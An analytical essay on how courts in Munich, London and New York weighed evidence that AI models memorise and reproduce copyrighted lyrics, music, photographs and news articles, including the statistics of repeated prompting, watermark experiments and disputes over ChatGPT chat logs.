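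GEMA filed one recording for each song, and the court held that this was enough because the core of the model is deterministic. Given the same input, it calculates the same probabilities every time, and randomness enters only when the system picks from them. That is correct, but it doesn't rule out a chance match. A model that had never been trained on "Atemlos" would be just as deterministic, and anyone who drew from its probabilities 176 times would have 176 chances of a match. The court's definition of steering doesn't solve this problem either, because repetition raises the odds of at least one match without changing the odds on any one try.

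### How likely was a lucky match?

Let *q* be the probability that a model never trained on a song would produce a recognisable match from one prompt. The table applies the formula for repeated extraction attempts, 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, to GEMA's prompts, using two assumed values of *q*.

| Song | Identical prompts | If *q* is one in a million | If *q* is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
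| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 0.018% | 16% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 0.012% | 12% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 0.0014% | 1.4% |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | 0.0012% | 1.2% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 0.0008% | 0.8% |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | 4 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |

Suno's generator makes two recordings per prompt, so the actual number of tries may have been twice as high. For "Atemlos", that would raise the 16% to about 30%.

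Goldman's ratio depends heavily on *q*. Suppose a model that has memorised "Atemlos" produces it on average once in 176 prompts. It then has a 63% chance of producing the song at least once in 176 prompts. A match is about 3,600 times as probable from this model as from one never trained on the song if *q* is one in a million, but only about four times as probable if *q* is one in a thousand.

In its reasons on memorisation, the court cites no measured value of *q* and no control songs. A control would have been simple to design. Someone could commission new songs in the same styles, keep the melodies secret, enter the lyrics, style and title as GEMA did, and count how often the generator produces the secret melody. The same experiment would test Suno's claim that lyrics narrow the choice of tune. By the 3/*n* limit, showing that *q* is below one in a million would take about three million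 recordings without a match, which would cost $45,000 at Suno's price of $30 for 2,000 songs. Comparing that many recordings with the secret melodies would require software.

There is a good case for deciding without such an experiment, because a model is extremely unlikely to match a whole tune unless it has learned it. Even if a model had a 50% chance of guessing each note, it would get 40 notes in a row right about once in a trillion attempts. A recognisable match can contain wrong notes, so it is more likely than that, but the resemblance for "Atemlos" went well beyond 40 notes. The recording had the same tempo and key as the original, followed it through verse, pre-chorus, chorus and post-chorus, and had a nearly identical chorus melody. It also ended the chorus phrase on a minor chord, where a German pop song of this type would normally resolve to a major one. Such unusual choices are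 stronger evidence than conventional features, because a model that had learned only the genre would probably get them wrong.

The number of songs also helps GEMA. If *q* were one in a thousand for every song and the tries were independent, the probability of matching all six by luck would be about one in ten billion. This assumes that GEMA chose the six songs before testing them. If it instead tried many songs and sued over the ones that matched, luck would be a more plausible explanation, because at one in a thousand its 3,779 prompts would produce about four lucky matches. The court set the other 3,441 prompts aside because they concerned other works, and it said GEMA did not have to explain why the model had memorised these six. Both points are fair answers to Suno's arguments, but neither shows how GEMA selected the songs. If *q* were one in a million, the selection would hardly matter,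 because all the prompts together would produce an average of 0.004 lucky matches.

The evidence is stronger for some songs than for others. The match for "Atemlos" is long and distinctive, but it took the most tries to produce. The "Mambo No. 5" refrain took at most four prompts, but it consists mainly of one two-bar motif and two variants over two alternating chords, so a model could more easily produce something similar by chance. For "Daddy Cool" the court described the recording as a simplified version of the original.

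GEMA lost one claim, that Suno had made the songs available to the public, because it had not filed the rest of the recordings it said it had. It said its prompts had produced more infringing outputs and that it had picked the most striking for each song, which Suno disputed in detail. Under German law, making a work available to the public means that people can get it at a time of their choosing. The judges held that a user who might need 176 attempts can't do that. GEMA had proved that the generator could produce the songs, but not how often. It won instead on a broader right of communication to the public. Conventus Law reports that, for this right, the court thought it enough if only every fourth or every 176th prompt yielded a similar track.

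### Why there was no expert

Suno asked for an expert on the disputed question, whether the six songs or parts of them were stored or memorised in the model. The court could refuse because of the rules German civil procedure sets for taking evidence. The claimant sets out its facts, and the defendant has to answer them specifically. A fact that the defendant doesn't properly dispute counts as admitted. The court takes evidence only on facts that are disputed and relevant, and then decides whether they are true by what the code calls free conviction. It may consider everything the parties have said and filed, and no rule requires a particular kind of proof for a particular kind of fact.

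In the Suno case, the company suggested that the composers might already have given their AI rights to someone else. The court found this denial insufficient to justify hearing evidence, because Suno had merely raised other possibilities and had not asserted any definite facts.

LG München I refused the expert on memorisation for several reasons. It said that whether parameters can be a reproduction is a legal question, which an expert can't answer. Suno wanted to prove that its model does not work like a big database, but the court had not assumed that it does, or that the recordings were exact copies. Suno's central claim was that outputs can't prove memorisation. The judges found that it had not engaged sufficiently with the studies GEMA had filed and had not plausibly explained how else the recordings could have come about. They also said that Suno's own technical report contained no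 facts an expert could have started from.

The last reason is the most open to criticism. Suno had argued instead that full lyrics and a style label narrow the possible music and that learned patterns determine the rest. The judges found this implausible based on their own account of how composers set words to music. That account is sound for composers, but the question was how this generator behaves when given the lyrics of a song it has never trained on. Nobody had presented evidence of this to the court, and an expert could have investigated it.

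Still, Suno was best placed to show it. It had the model and could have run control songs for its own report. It had already filed an analysis of GEMA's prompts, and it keeps finished recordings on its servers, so it could probably have counted the matches too. Suno never suggested that the matches were due to chance. Its lawyers even came close to explaining them when they wrote that training data can contain several versions of a work, that this strengthens the links between the music and details such as the title or lyrics, and that a prompt with rare details of this kind then leads to mostly similar music. After that, the court had little reason to investigate chance on its own initiative.

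GEMA had asked the court to shift part of the burden of explanation to Suno, because everything technical happened inside Suno's business. The judges did not formally do so, since they said the evidence had convinced them. But they required Suno to offer a plausible alternative, which had much the same effect in practice. This is reasonable when the defendant controls the model, but it would be unfair to one that did not train the model and had no means of testing it.

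Since nobody can point to a tune in the weights, an expert could usefully have done only the same comparison of outputs, with controls and a count of the failures. LG München I cited one study of this general kind, *Bob's Confetti* (Roh and colleagues, 2025). *Bob's Confetti* tested Suno's generator with nonsense words that imitated the sound of real lyrics, and the output often came very close to the original music. This makes it hard to argue that GEMA's matches were freak results, but it doesn't measure how often the lyrics of an unfamiliar song would produce its melody.

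The court also refused an expert on whether the recordings resembled the songs. The legal test is what an average listener would recognise, and the judges counted themselves as average listeners. They listened to the recordings and compared the scores, mostly using the transcriptions in a report GEMA filed, which they considered the most complete. Suno's transcriptions differed only in places. This refusal is easier to defend than the earlier one, because anyone with the recordings can check the comparison.

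However, this approach loosened the definition of memorisation. In the OpenAI case, the court had referred to the parameters taking over training data completely. In the Suno case, it was enough that they took over part of a work's content, beyond mere patterns, and that the work was recognisable. Some loosening is unavoidable with music, because audio models discard fine detail by design. But recognisability is a test for infringement, and Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorisation is stricter because it requires a near-exact copy. A researcher could therefore accept every comparison the judges made and still doubt that the "Daddy Cool" recording proves memorisation.

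### Appeals and the European Court

The same chamber of the court wrote both judgments, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other. The tests may also be hard to repeat, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its German chatbot in April 2025, five months before the hearing, and Suno says it has since added filters that block copyrighted lyrics.

OpenAI's appeal to the Munich Higher Regional Court was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The Suno judgment was also open to appeal, and Conventus Law expected any appeal to focus on the 176 prompts, the standard for memorisation and the ruling on training in the United States. A German appeal court normally accepts the first court's findings of fact, but it can reopen them if specific points give it reason to doubt them. The missing controls are a possible reason in the Suno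 case, but a much weaker one for the lyrics.

The legal side may depend on the Court of Justice of the European Union. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Munich judges saw no need to refer the OpenAI case to that court and pointed to a Hungarian case already pending there. In that case, Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and of reproducing the articles in Gemini's answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion, a proposed ruling that the judges are free to reject, on 3 November 2026.

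Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the articles. He therefore advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to reject the questions about training as hypothetical. His second reason was that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the kind of use the publishers' right covers. He still discussed the hypothetical questions, including the status of the trained model itself, but warned that some of his views were provisional. According to the Court's press release on the opinion, *Abogado General Szpunar* (2026), he considers that EU law generally permits training on protected works under its exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data for patterns. The judges then began deliberating and will rule later.

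The Munich court also accepts that the exception can apply to AI training. It holds that the exception covers copies made to prepare the training data but not works that remain memorised in the finished model. A general permission to train does not settle whether memorised works are covered, so the opinion is compatible with the Munich judgments at least on this question.

The inference in Munich was possible because OpenAI and Suno had both accepted that the works were in their training data. In the Hungarian case, Like Company had no such admission from Google. Its evidence from outputs could not make up for this, because Gemini fetches web pages while it is answering. If Gemini's reply contained a passage from one of the articles, Gemini might have just fetched it from the publisher's website, in which case the passage would not be evidence of what the weights contain.

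## Party experts and notified experiments in Getty Images v Stability AI

In London, Getty and Stability each hired an expert, whereas the Munich judges decided without appointing one. Each side had to notify the other of its experiments and what it wanted them to prove, as Mrs Justice Joanna Smith described in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). By the end, the experts agreed on almost everything, including that neither side had run an experiment large enough to show how often Stable Diffusion put a Getty watermark on a picture.

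Getty's original case was much larger, and claimed that Stability had copied millions of its photographs to train the model and that some of the model's outputs infringed its copyright. Getty dropped both claims shortly before closing submissions. It dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and the outputs claim because Stability had blocked the prompts behind its examples. The law firm Milbank suggests that Getty may also have dropped the outputs claim because it was relying on only 13 representative examples when the trial began.

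One remaining dispute was whether Stability infringed Getty's trade marks when Stable Diffusion generated pictures with "Getty Images" or "iStock" watermarks. The other was whether the weights were an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs. The watermark experiments were the ones that mattered in the end.

### Narrowing the dispute before trial

Getty couldn't prove its rights in millions of photographs one at a time, so the parties worked from samples. Getty put forward 28 works, and Stability agreed not to contest that 17 of them were used to train versions 1.4, 2.0 and XL, a fact that would have been hard for an outsider to prove. The parties also chose 14 licence agreements to represent 14 groups, and the court's finding on each would apply to the rest of its group.

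The parties also had to settle which model they were arguing about. "Stable Diffusion" is a series of models, and Stability trained version 2.0 from scratch on a new dataset, so a watermark from version 1.4 proves little about version XL. A court order listed the versions in dispute and how testers would access them. Testers could download most of them from the public site Hugging Face, but had to use version 1.6 through Stability's own service. Anyone who runs the same weights with the same prompt, settings and seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) gets practically the same picture, so the other side could check most results independently.

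The parties exchanged notices of experiments on 23 December 2024 and replied a month later. Stability gave notice of a second set in March 2025, and Getty replied to that too. In the replies, each side had to take a position on the other's results. Getty admitted, for example, that Stability's second set had produced no watermarks. But it refused to admit Stability's claim that none of the 1,000 prompts in the first set was a Getty caption. Stability had not explained how it had checked this, and the judge declined to accept the claim.

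Getty's expert was Hany Farid of Berkeley, who specialises in digital forensics and image analysis. Stability's was Thomas Brox of Freiburg, known for creating the U-Net, a network design that Stable Diffusion uses. They wrote a joint statement of the points they agreed on. The judge then asked for a statement of their disagreements, but it mostly recorded further agreement. Shortly before the trial closed, she also had them write an agreed technical primer, a summary of how the technology works, which she used for the explanations in her judgment. The primer would probably have helped her more at the start. The parties had arrived with a list of 57 issues and, at her suggestion, added two decision trees that set out a route through the main questions.

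The High Court of Justice found no substantive conflict between the two experts on any issue left in the case, so Brewer's problem of choosing between equally qualified experts hardly arose. Each expert also conceded points that hurt his own side, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, Getty complained in closing that Stability's lawyers had not shown Brox some evidence that could have been relevant to his opinions. The judge agreed, though she thought his answers under cross-examination were sound anyway.

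### What Getty's prompts produced

Farid worked with Emma Varty, a solicitor at Getty's law firm. They used four kinds of prompt:

- Varty copied long captions word for word from Getty's websites.
- Farid had ChatGPT re-word those captions.
- Varty wrote prompts in the style of the captions, including one about an invented footballer, Fred Smith, celebrating a win over Arsenal.
- Varty wrote short prompts with the phrases "news photo" or "vector art", which she understood might produce watermarks.

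The table shows how many watermarked pictures Getty relied on from each version. The last two columns give the judge's conclusion on whether at least one real user in the United Kingdom had come across each watermark.

| Version | Copied captions | Re-worded captions | Other prompts | Getty mark in real use | iStock mark in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | Proved | Proved |
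| 1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | Proved | Proved |
| 1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | Proved | Proved |
| 2.0 | 8 | none listed | 8 | Proved | Not proved |
| 2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | Proved | Not proved |
| XL | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not proved | Not proved |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not proved | Not proved |

These counts leave out the failed attempts, so they can't be turned into rates. For XL and 1.6, Getty made 2,600 attempts with prompts designed to produce watermarks, and got none. Its separate tests for the abandoned claim about outputs produced four, one on a picture of the actor Donald Glover from XL and three on pictures of a Brisbane stadium from 1.6. So the later versions could also produce watermarks, but apparently much less readily.

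Brox compared Getty's experiments to academic attacks, in which researchers try to force a particular output from a model. He didn't mean this as a criticism, and he accepted the experiments as valid "proof of existence". Farid agreed that the experiments could not show how likely an ordinary user was to see a watermark. He also accepted that using Getty captions to prompt a model trained on Getty pictures made watermarks more likely, and that he couldn't say by how much. Varty said she would not have rejected a prompt that produced watermarks just because the pictures were ugly or ridiculous.

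### What Stability's prompts missed

For its first set of experiments, Stability drew 1,000 prompts at random from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts from users of early versions of Stable Diffusion. It generated 4,000 pictures with each of versions 1.4, 2.1, XL and 1.6, and found no watermarks. For the second set, it used 525 captions that customers had typed into Getty's AI image generator, made about 2,100 pictures with each version, and again found no watermarks, except perhaps in one picture that Farid pointed out.

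Stability's experiments found no watermarks in pictures from version 1.4, even though Stability itself accepted that watermarks from the 1.x versions were "non-trivial". Finding none in these experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't produce them. By the 3/*n* limit, 4,000 pictures without a watermark are compatible with a rate of up to about one in 1,300, and the limit is higher if the four pictures from each prompt tend to be alike. Stability's founder reportedly said in October 2022 that users of DreamStudio, its web service, had made 170 million pictures. At one in 1,300, about 130,000 of those would have had watermarks.

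Brox conceded that a million samples would have been better. He also agreed that the DiffusionDB prompts probably under-estimated how common watermarks were, because the collection may lean towards artists. The experts had already agreed that Getty's prompts probably over-estimated it. The true figure for ordinary use lay between the two estimates, and neither party had measured it.

The frequency of watermarks varies so much between prompts that a single figure would be misleading. Before the first public release, a Stability employee estimated that a watermark appeared in one of every 20 to 25 architectural pictures. In October 2022, a user told Getty about a prompt that produced an iStock watermark well over half the time. Estimating how often watermarks appear in practice therefore requires knowing which prompts people use.

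### Ten thousand real prompts

Getty claimed that ordinary users paste its captions into Stable Diffusion. Stability produced evidence bearing on this claim, a random sample of 10,000 prompts that users had submitted to XL and 1.6 on three days in March and April 2025. Getty agreed to the protocol beforehand and chose the dates, so Stability couldn't pick days that suited it.

Getty's evidence for that claim came from its own generator. Andrea Gagliano, who runs its AI work, presented 690 prompts out of 470,000 that matched Getty captions for at least five words. That is about 15 in every 10,000 prompts, including eight that matched for at least ten words. The corresponding numbers in Stability's sample were one and zero, and the one match was a phrase anybody might write, "a flower in the middle of the desert". If users of Stable Diffusion copied captions as often as Getty's customers did,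 a random sample of this size would have about a one in 3,000 chance of containing no ten-word match. Gagliano accepted the comparison under cross-examination, and the judge held that users of the two generators behave differently.

Getty's lawyers then argued that the sample was too small. The judge gave this little weight because they had agreed to it and had earlier proposed five sets of 2,000 prompts. The objection had statistical merit, because a sample of 10,000 with no long matches is compatible with a true rate of up to three in 10,000. According to one article in evidence, Stability's official channels produced 2 million pictures a day, so up to 600 a day could have come from copied captions. The sample also covered only people using the later versions in 2025, but the judge applied it to Stable Diffusion users in general. People trying version 1.4 in 2022 may have typed different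 prompts.

Even so, this was the most useful experiment in the case. Both sides had agreed on its design before either knew the result, so they could argue only about what the result meant.

### From "possible" to "at least once"

Getty had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that each version had generated at least one watermark for a user in the United Kingdom. Stability had not pleaded that a few watermarks would be too trivial to matter, so Getty didn't need to prove how often they appeared. Because the user had to be real, the judge counted Getty's experiments only where the prompts resembled what real people type.

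The judge rejected the copied, re-worded and imitation captions because she had no evidence that anyone used them. She accepted "vector art" because a real user had typed it in August 2022 and got iStock watermarks, and because Getty's tests gave the same result on versions 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. Hugging Face had also passed on a warning about the phrase to Stability's founder that September. For "news photo" she had only one example, a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, and it came from version 1.5, which was not part of the case. She combined it with Farid's evidence that users of a rival generator often add stock phrases to get a realistic look. None of the real users' pictures was shown to come from the United Kingdom, but nobody suggested that the model behaves differently there.

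This reasoning is sound for the early versions because so many people used them. If British users made a million pictures with one version, there would be a 96% chance that at least one picture had a watermark, even if the watermark appeared in only one picture in 300,000 on average.

The finding on XL and 1.6 is harder to interpret, because by the same arithmetic even a very low rate would have produced a watermark somewhere. The judge relied mainly on the absence of complaints. Users had posted watermarked pictures from earlier versions on Reddit, but Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter and found none from the released later versions. One picture that Getty attributed to XL dated from March 2023, over a month before the first public release. Internal messages showed that Stability's staff were working to remove watermarked pictures from the training data at that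 time.

All this is good evidence that watermarks had become much rarer. The judge went further and inferred that the filtering had been effective enough to prevent watermarks except with contrived prompts. The evidence doesn't quite support that inference, because both experts said that no filter is perfect, and Brox only assumed that the later one was better. Getty lost on these versions because it had the burden of proof, which would have been enough without the inference.

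Stability held better evidence. In June 2024 its lawyers told Getty's that the company had over 243 million pictures made by DreamStudio users. They said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be "incredibly expensive". Getty decided not to ask for them. The judge later remarked that Getty could have analysed or sampled this material and couldn't complain about the result.

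A random sample would have taken little work to check. At the stated speed, 300,000 pictures would take about 35 minutes to transfer, and a person looking at one picture a second could check them in 83 hours. If watermarks appeared in at least one picture in 100,000, a random sample of 300,000 would have at least a 95% chance of containing one. The parties would still have needed records of which model version made each picture and where the user was. Neither side seems to have proposed such a sample, although they later agreed on one for prompts.

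The trade mark ruling rested on three example pictures, two from the 1.x versions with iStock watermarks and one from version 2.1 with a Getty watermark. The judge called her findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

### Why nobody contested what the weights store

Getty did not claim that the weights stored its photographs, so it relied on a provision of the UK's 1988 copyright act under which an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. This argument would have covered every Getty photograph used in training, whereas a claim based on memorisation would have required separate proof for each one.

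The judge held that an article can be intangible, which helped Getty, but that to be an infringing copy it must at some point have contained a copy. She drew on a 2004 case in which a memory chip was an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it contained a copy of a computer game's data. She found that the weights had never contained any of Getty's works.

The judge relied on little evidence for this finding because she needed little. Nobody challenged Brox's comparison of file sizes. In a similarly narrow joint statement, the experts agreed that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of billions of images. They also agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures "nearly identical" to training images, and wrote in the primer that a network can use some of its weights to memorise individual patterns while most represent general ones. The High Court recorded all of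 this and noted that there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works.

By then, researchers had already extracted training images from Stable Diffusion, including the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. The experts cited a study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that found memorisation of images that had 200 to 3,000 duplicates in the training data. Repetition matters for pictures, as it does for text. The primer adds that each training step changes the weights based on a whole batch of pictures, so a picture that appears only once has little effect. Most stock photographs probably don't recur that often, so Getty might have struggled to prove memorisation of its sample works even if it had tried.

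The experts thought the model had learned Getty's watermark because it appeared on many different pictures, and they described this too as memorisation. Getty won part of its trade mark claim because the model had memorised the watermark. Its copyright claim failed because nobody had shown that the model had memorised a photograph.

### How far London and Munich disagree

The table sets the two cases side by side.

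| | London | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An image generator | Two language models and a music generator |
| Claimant's case on the weights | They store no copies, but making them involved copying | They contain the works |
| Evidence that specific works were in the weights | None | Recognisable lyrics and tunes in the outputs |
| Experts | One for each side | None appointed by the court |
| Legal question | Whether the weights are an "infringing copy" | Whether memorisation is a reproduction |

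If the London court had heard GEMA's evidence, it might have decided differently. On Smith's reading of the statute, an article that contains a copy, even briefly, can be an infringing copy. A claimant who proved that a model had memorised a protected photograph would therefore meet the condition that Getty failed to meet, provided the court accepted memorisation as storage.

The two courts might really disagree about that proviso. Smith described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features. OpenAI described its parameters in much the same way in Munich, but the judges there held that the form of storage makes no difference. An English court with proof of extraction would have to decide whether patterns from which someone can reconstruct a picture are a stored copy of it. Smith didn't have to decide this, because Getty hadn't shown her a picture that could be reconstructed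 from the weights.

The London evidence is easier to recheck than the Munich evidence. Stability published the weights of most of the disputed versions, so a sceptic can still run Varty's prompts on them, whereas OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4 from its chatbot. But the claim tested in London was also easier to judge, since anyone can see a watermark. The Munich judges had to decide whether an output matched a particular work closely enough to conclude that it came from the weights.

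### The appeal and the cost

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" on 16 December 2025. She said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally, as Tobitt (2025) reported in the trade paper Press Gazette. According to Mondaq, she refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. She also had the order record that Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claim and that the court had not ruled on it.

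Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the 2026 Court of Appeal hearing. The court appears not to have ruled by early December. Getty still argues that something can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, so it can win even if the finding that the weights store none of its works stands.

Reaching these findings was slow and expensive. Getty sued in January 2023 and got its judgment in November 2025. It said it had spent millions of pounds on the case, according to Tobitt. The judge wrote of "almost unprecedented levels of case management", with frequent hearings in the six months before the trial. At the trial, 19 witnesses gave evidence. Much of that work went into claims that Getty then abandoned. By the time of the judgment, DreamStudio offered only XL and 1.6, and Getty had failed to prove that either version had produced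 a watermark in real use.

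## Access, counting and admissibility in United States copyright cases

In New York, the publishers and authors suing OpenAI sought ChatGPT users' conversations and spent more than a year and a half getting a usable sample. Getty never asked for the equivalent material, the 243 million pictures that DreamStudio users had made. The New York plaintiffs relied on discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can make the other hand over documents and data, open its systems for inspection and answer questions under oath. German civil procedure offers far less discovery, and GEMA had to rely on outputs.

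The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. A dozen similar cases were later combined before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as Hendrix (2026) recounts in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang has handled most of the disputes over evidence. The main legal question is whether training on copyrighted works was fair use, a defence that OpenAI must prove. Courts consider the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the works, among other things, so it matters how often ChatGPT gives users the plaintiffs' text.

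### A room in San Francisco

In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI what Times journalism its training data contained. That September, OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the datasets efficiently. It offered instead to let the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts run their own searches in a "sandbox", a set of laptops in a single room in San Francisco, and Wang agreed.

In a motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026), as the five groups of publishers call themselves, describe what followed. They counted nearly a dozen interruptions in the first week, and they say OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one machine in November. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that the Times had asked for a change to the machine's setup, that the change wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive the Times was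 using wrongly, and that the Times only had to run its searches again. In both accounts, the plaintiffs' experts were working on equipment that OpenAI controlled.

In April 2026 an OpenAI engineer, Vincent Monaco, testified for the company a second time, because Wang had found him poorly prepared the first time. According to the News Plaintiffs, he revealed that OpenAI had been able to run such searches all along. Its staff had begun Project Giraffe in 2022, before ChatGPT's launch. They had built tools to find the publishers' text in the training data and had narrowed the results to passages that a model was likely to regurgitate. By June 2023 they had also collected 78 million chats, with personal details removed. The public version of the motion omits much of the testimony, so this account is largely the publishers' description. OpenAI accuses the publishers of trying to "rewrite history"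 (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026).

If the description is right, Giraffe's results are better evidence of memorisation than anything the plaintiffs could find in the sandbox, because they concern what a model was likely to output, whereas a search of the training data shows only that an article was included.

Some of the training data no longer exists. The class plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) says that legal concerns led OpenAI to delete two collections of books in 2022 that came from the pirate library LibGen. For the purposes of its own motion, OpenAI does not dispute that it trained some models on one or more books by the plaintiffs.

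### How the sample was drawn

OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost of retrieving and de-identifying that many and offered 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step.

OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample, objecting that full production was disproportionate and would invade the privacy of people uninvolved in the case. It proposed to search the 20 million chats itself and produce the relevant ones. In a letter to Wang, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "a pretext". Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million de-identified chats, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein considered the privacy interest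 weaker than in the wiretapping case OpenAI had cited, because users had voluntarily given their conversations to the company.

The ruling affected the counting as well as privacy. If OpenAI had done the search, it would have determined what counted as a match by choosing the search terms, and the publishers could not have looked for anything those terms missed.

OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per chat. Wang called the data "unusable". A less redacted version followed on 22 January, a week before fact discovery closed, and the publishers say it still hides many of their names and web domains. Redaction can easily lower a count of copied news, because de-identification tools remove names and news articles are full of them. One missing name in the middle of a 40-word passage leaves two fragments that a search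 for long matches may skip.

OpenAI also replaced some of the selected chats because they were missing. It had deleted more than a million of them, although Wang had ordered it in May 2025 to preserve its logs, and another 731,402 had failed in processing. The News Plaintiffs say it replaced 10% of the sample, but the two figures they give add up to about 9%. They argue that the replacements leave too few chats in which ChatGPT fetched web pages.

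In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more chats, from before it installed a filter against regurgitation, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports. These appear to be the 78 million from Project Giraffe and another 10 million.

In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI by barring it from relying on the 20 million chats for any purpose. They also asked the court to find, and to tell the jury, that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" regurgitation or would have shown it if OpenAI had produced them properly. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were complaining about routine discovery practice, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

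American courts may treat a fact as established to penalise a party that withheld the evidence for it. This is sensible because a developer could otherwise benefit from deleting its logs. But such a finding would reflect OpenAI's conduct in the lawsuit, and nobody should later cite it as a measurement of what ChatGPT outputs.

### The prompts behind Exhibit J

Exhibit J of the Times's complaint contained examples of outputs that copied the newspaper's articles. OpenAI said in 2024 that the Times had manipulated its prompts to force these results. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own request to Wang in March 2026, asking for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it.

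The request is reasonable because the examples, like the six recordings that GEMA chose, prove that the model could produce the text, but only a full record of the attempts would show how hard it was to get the model to do so. American rules make this record difficult to get. An expert who will testify has to disclose the facts and data behind the opinion, but the rules largely shield a consultant who helped prepare a case and won't testify. In London, both sides had to describe their experiments in advance and respond to each other's results, so the number of attempts became known without a separate dispute.

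The News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI searched the logs of its API, the interface for software developers, for the Exhibit J examples soon after the Times sued. OpenAI may therefore already have had part of the answer. The plaintiffs also say OpenAI has since destroyed nearly all of those logs.

### What each side counted

Both sides searched the chats for the plaintiffs' works, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported the results in two briefs, both titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment*. One answers the news publishers, and the other, in the authors' case, concerns 212 books. The table converts the percentages in both briefs into matches per million chats.

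| Who counted | Works | What counted as a match | Matches per million chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | News articles | "Verbatim regurgitation": 24 in 20 million chats | 1.2 |
| Experts for the Times and the Daily News group | Their own articles | "Regurgitation", no rule given | 1.1 |
| Expert for Ziff Davis | Its own articles | "Regurgitation", no rule given | 0.2 |
| Expert for the Center for Investigative Reporting | Its own articles | "Regurgitation", no rule given | 0.08 |
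| Expert for The Intercept | Its own articles | "Regurgitation", no rule given | 0.02 |
| OpenAI's expert | Books | "Verbatim or near-verbatim": 14 in 20 million chats | 0.7 |
| The authors' side | Books | "Regurgitation", no rule given: 31 in 108 million chats | 0.3 |

Every figure in the table, including those from the plaintiffs' experts, comes from OpenAI's briefs. The book authors argue in their own motion that the models reproduce their books to users, but the evidence is blacked out in the public version.

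The rows are not directly comparable. At The Intercept's rate, 20 million chats would contain only 0.4 of a match, so its expert must have searched a larger set. Each publisher's expert also counted only that publisher's articles, while OpenAI's expert counted articles from all the publishers. OpenAI's headline figure for books, that "at most" 0.00007% of chats regurgitated them, is 14 divided by 20 million chats. OpenAI could have reported a rate about five times lower by dividing by the 95 million separate outputs in those chats.

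All the matches were short. The longest from news articles were 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 from books, 12 were 32 words or fewer, and the other two were 67 and 122 words.

### Why the definition matters more than the sample

If the events are rare and independent, a count of 24 in 20 million chats gives a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 36, or 0.8 to 1.8 per million chats. The 120 million chats that the publishers wanted would have narrowed this to about 1.0 to 1.4 per million. Twenty million chats were enough to estimate the overall rate. A larger sample would mainly have helped a small outlet such as The Intercept, whose articles hardly ever appear.

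The replaced chats matter somewhat more. If OpenAI replaced 1.73 million chats, and the originals contained copied news ten times as often as the rest, the true rate would be about 2.1 per million instead of 1.2. For the rate to reach 12 per million, the originals would need to have contained copied news about a hundred times as often. That is unlikely but not absurd, because someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a paywall has a reason to delete the conversation. The sample also leaves out groups of users, such as businesses on enterprise accounts.

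A different definition of a match could change the result much more. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues shortened the required match from 50 tokens to ten in their tests of OLMo 2, the share of passages that counted as matches rose tenfold. OpenAI's news brief gives no minimum length for its 24 matches. An adjudicator would also need to know whether the expert excluded text that the user had pasted in, text that ChatGPT had fetched from the web, and speeches or documents that the article quotes. Matches to such text are not evidence that the weights contain the article, although printing a fetched article may still infringe copyright. The expert could estimate how many such matches remain by running the search for articles published after the model's training ended, the same kind of control that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used.

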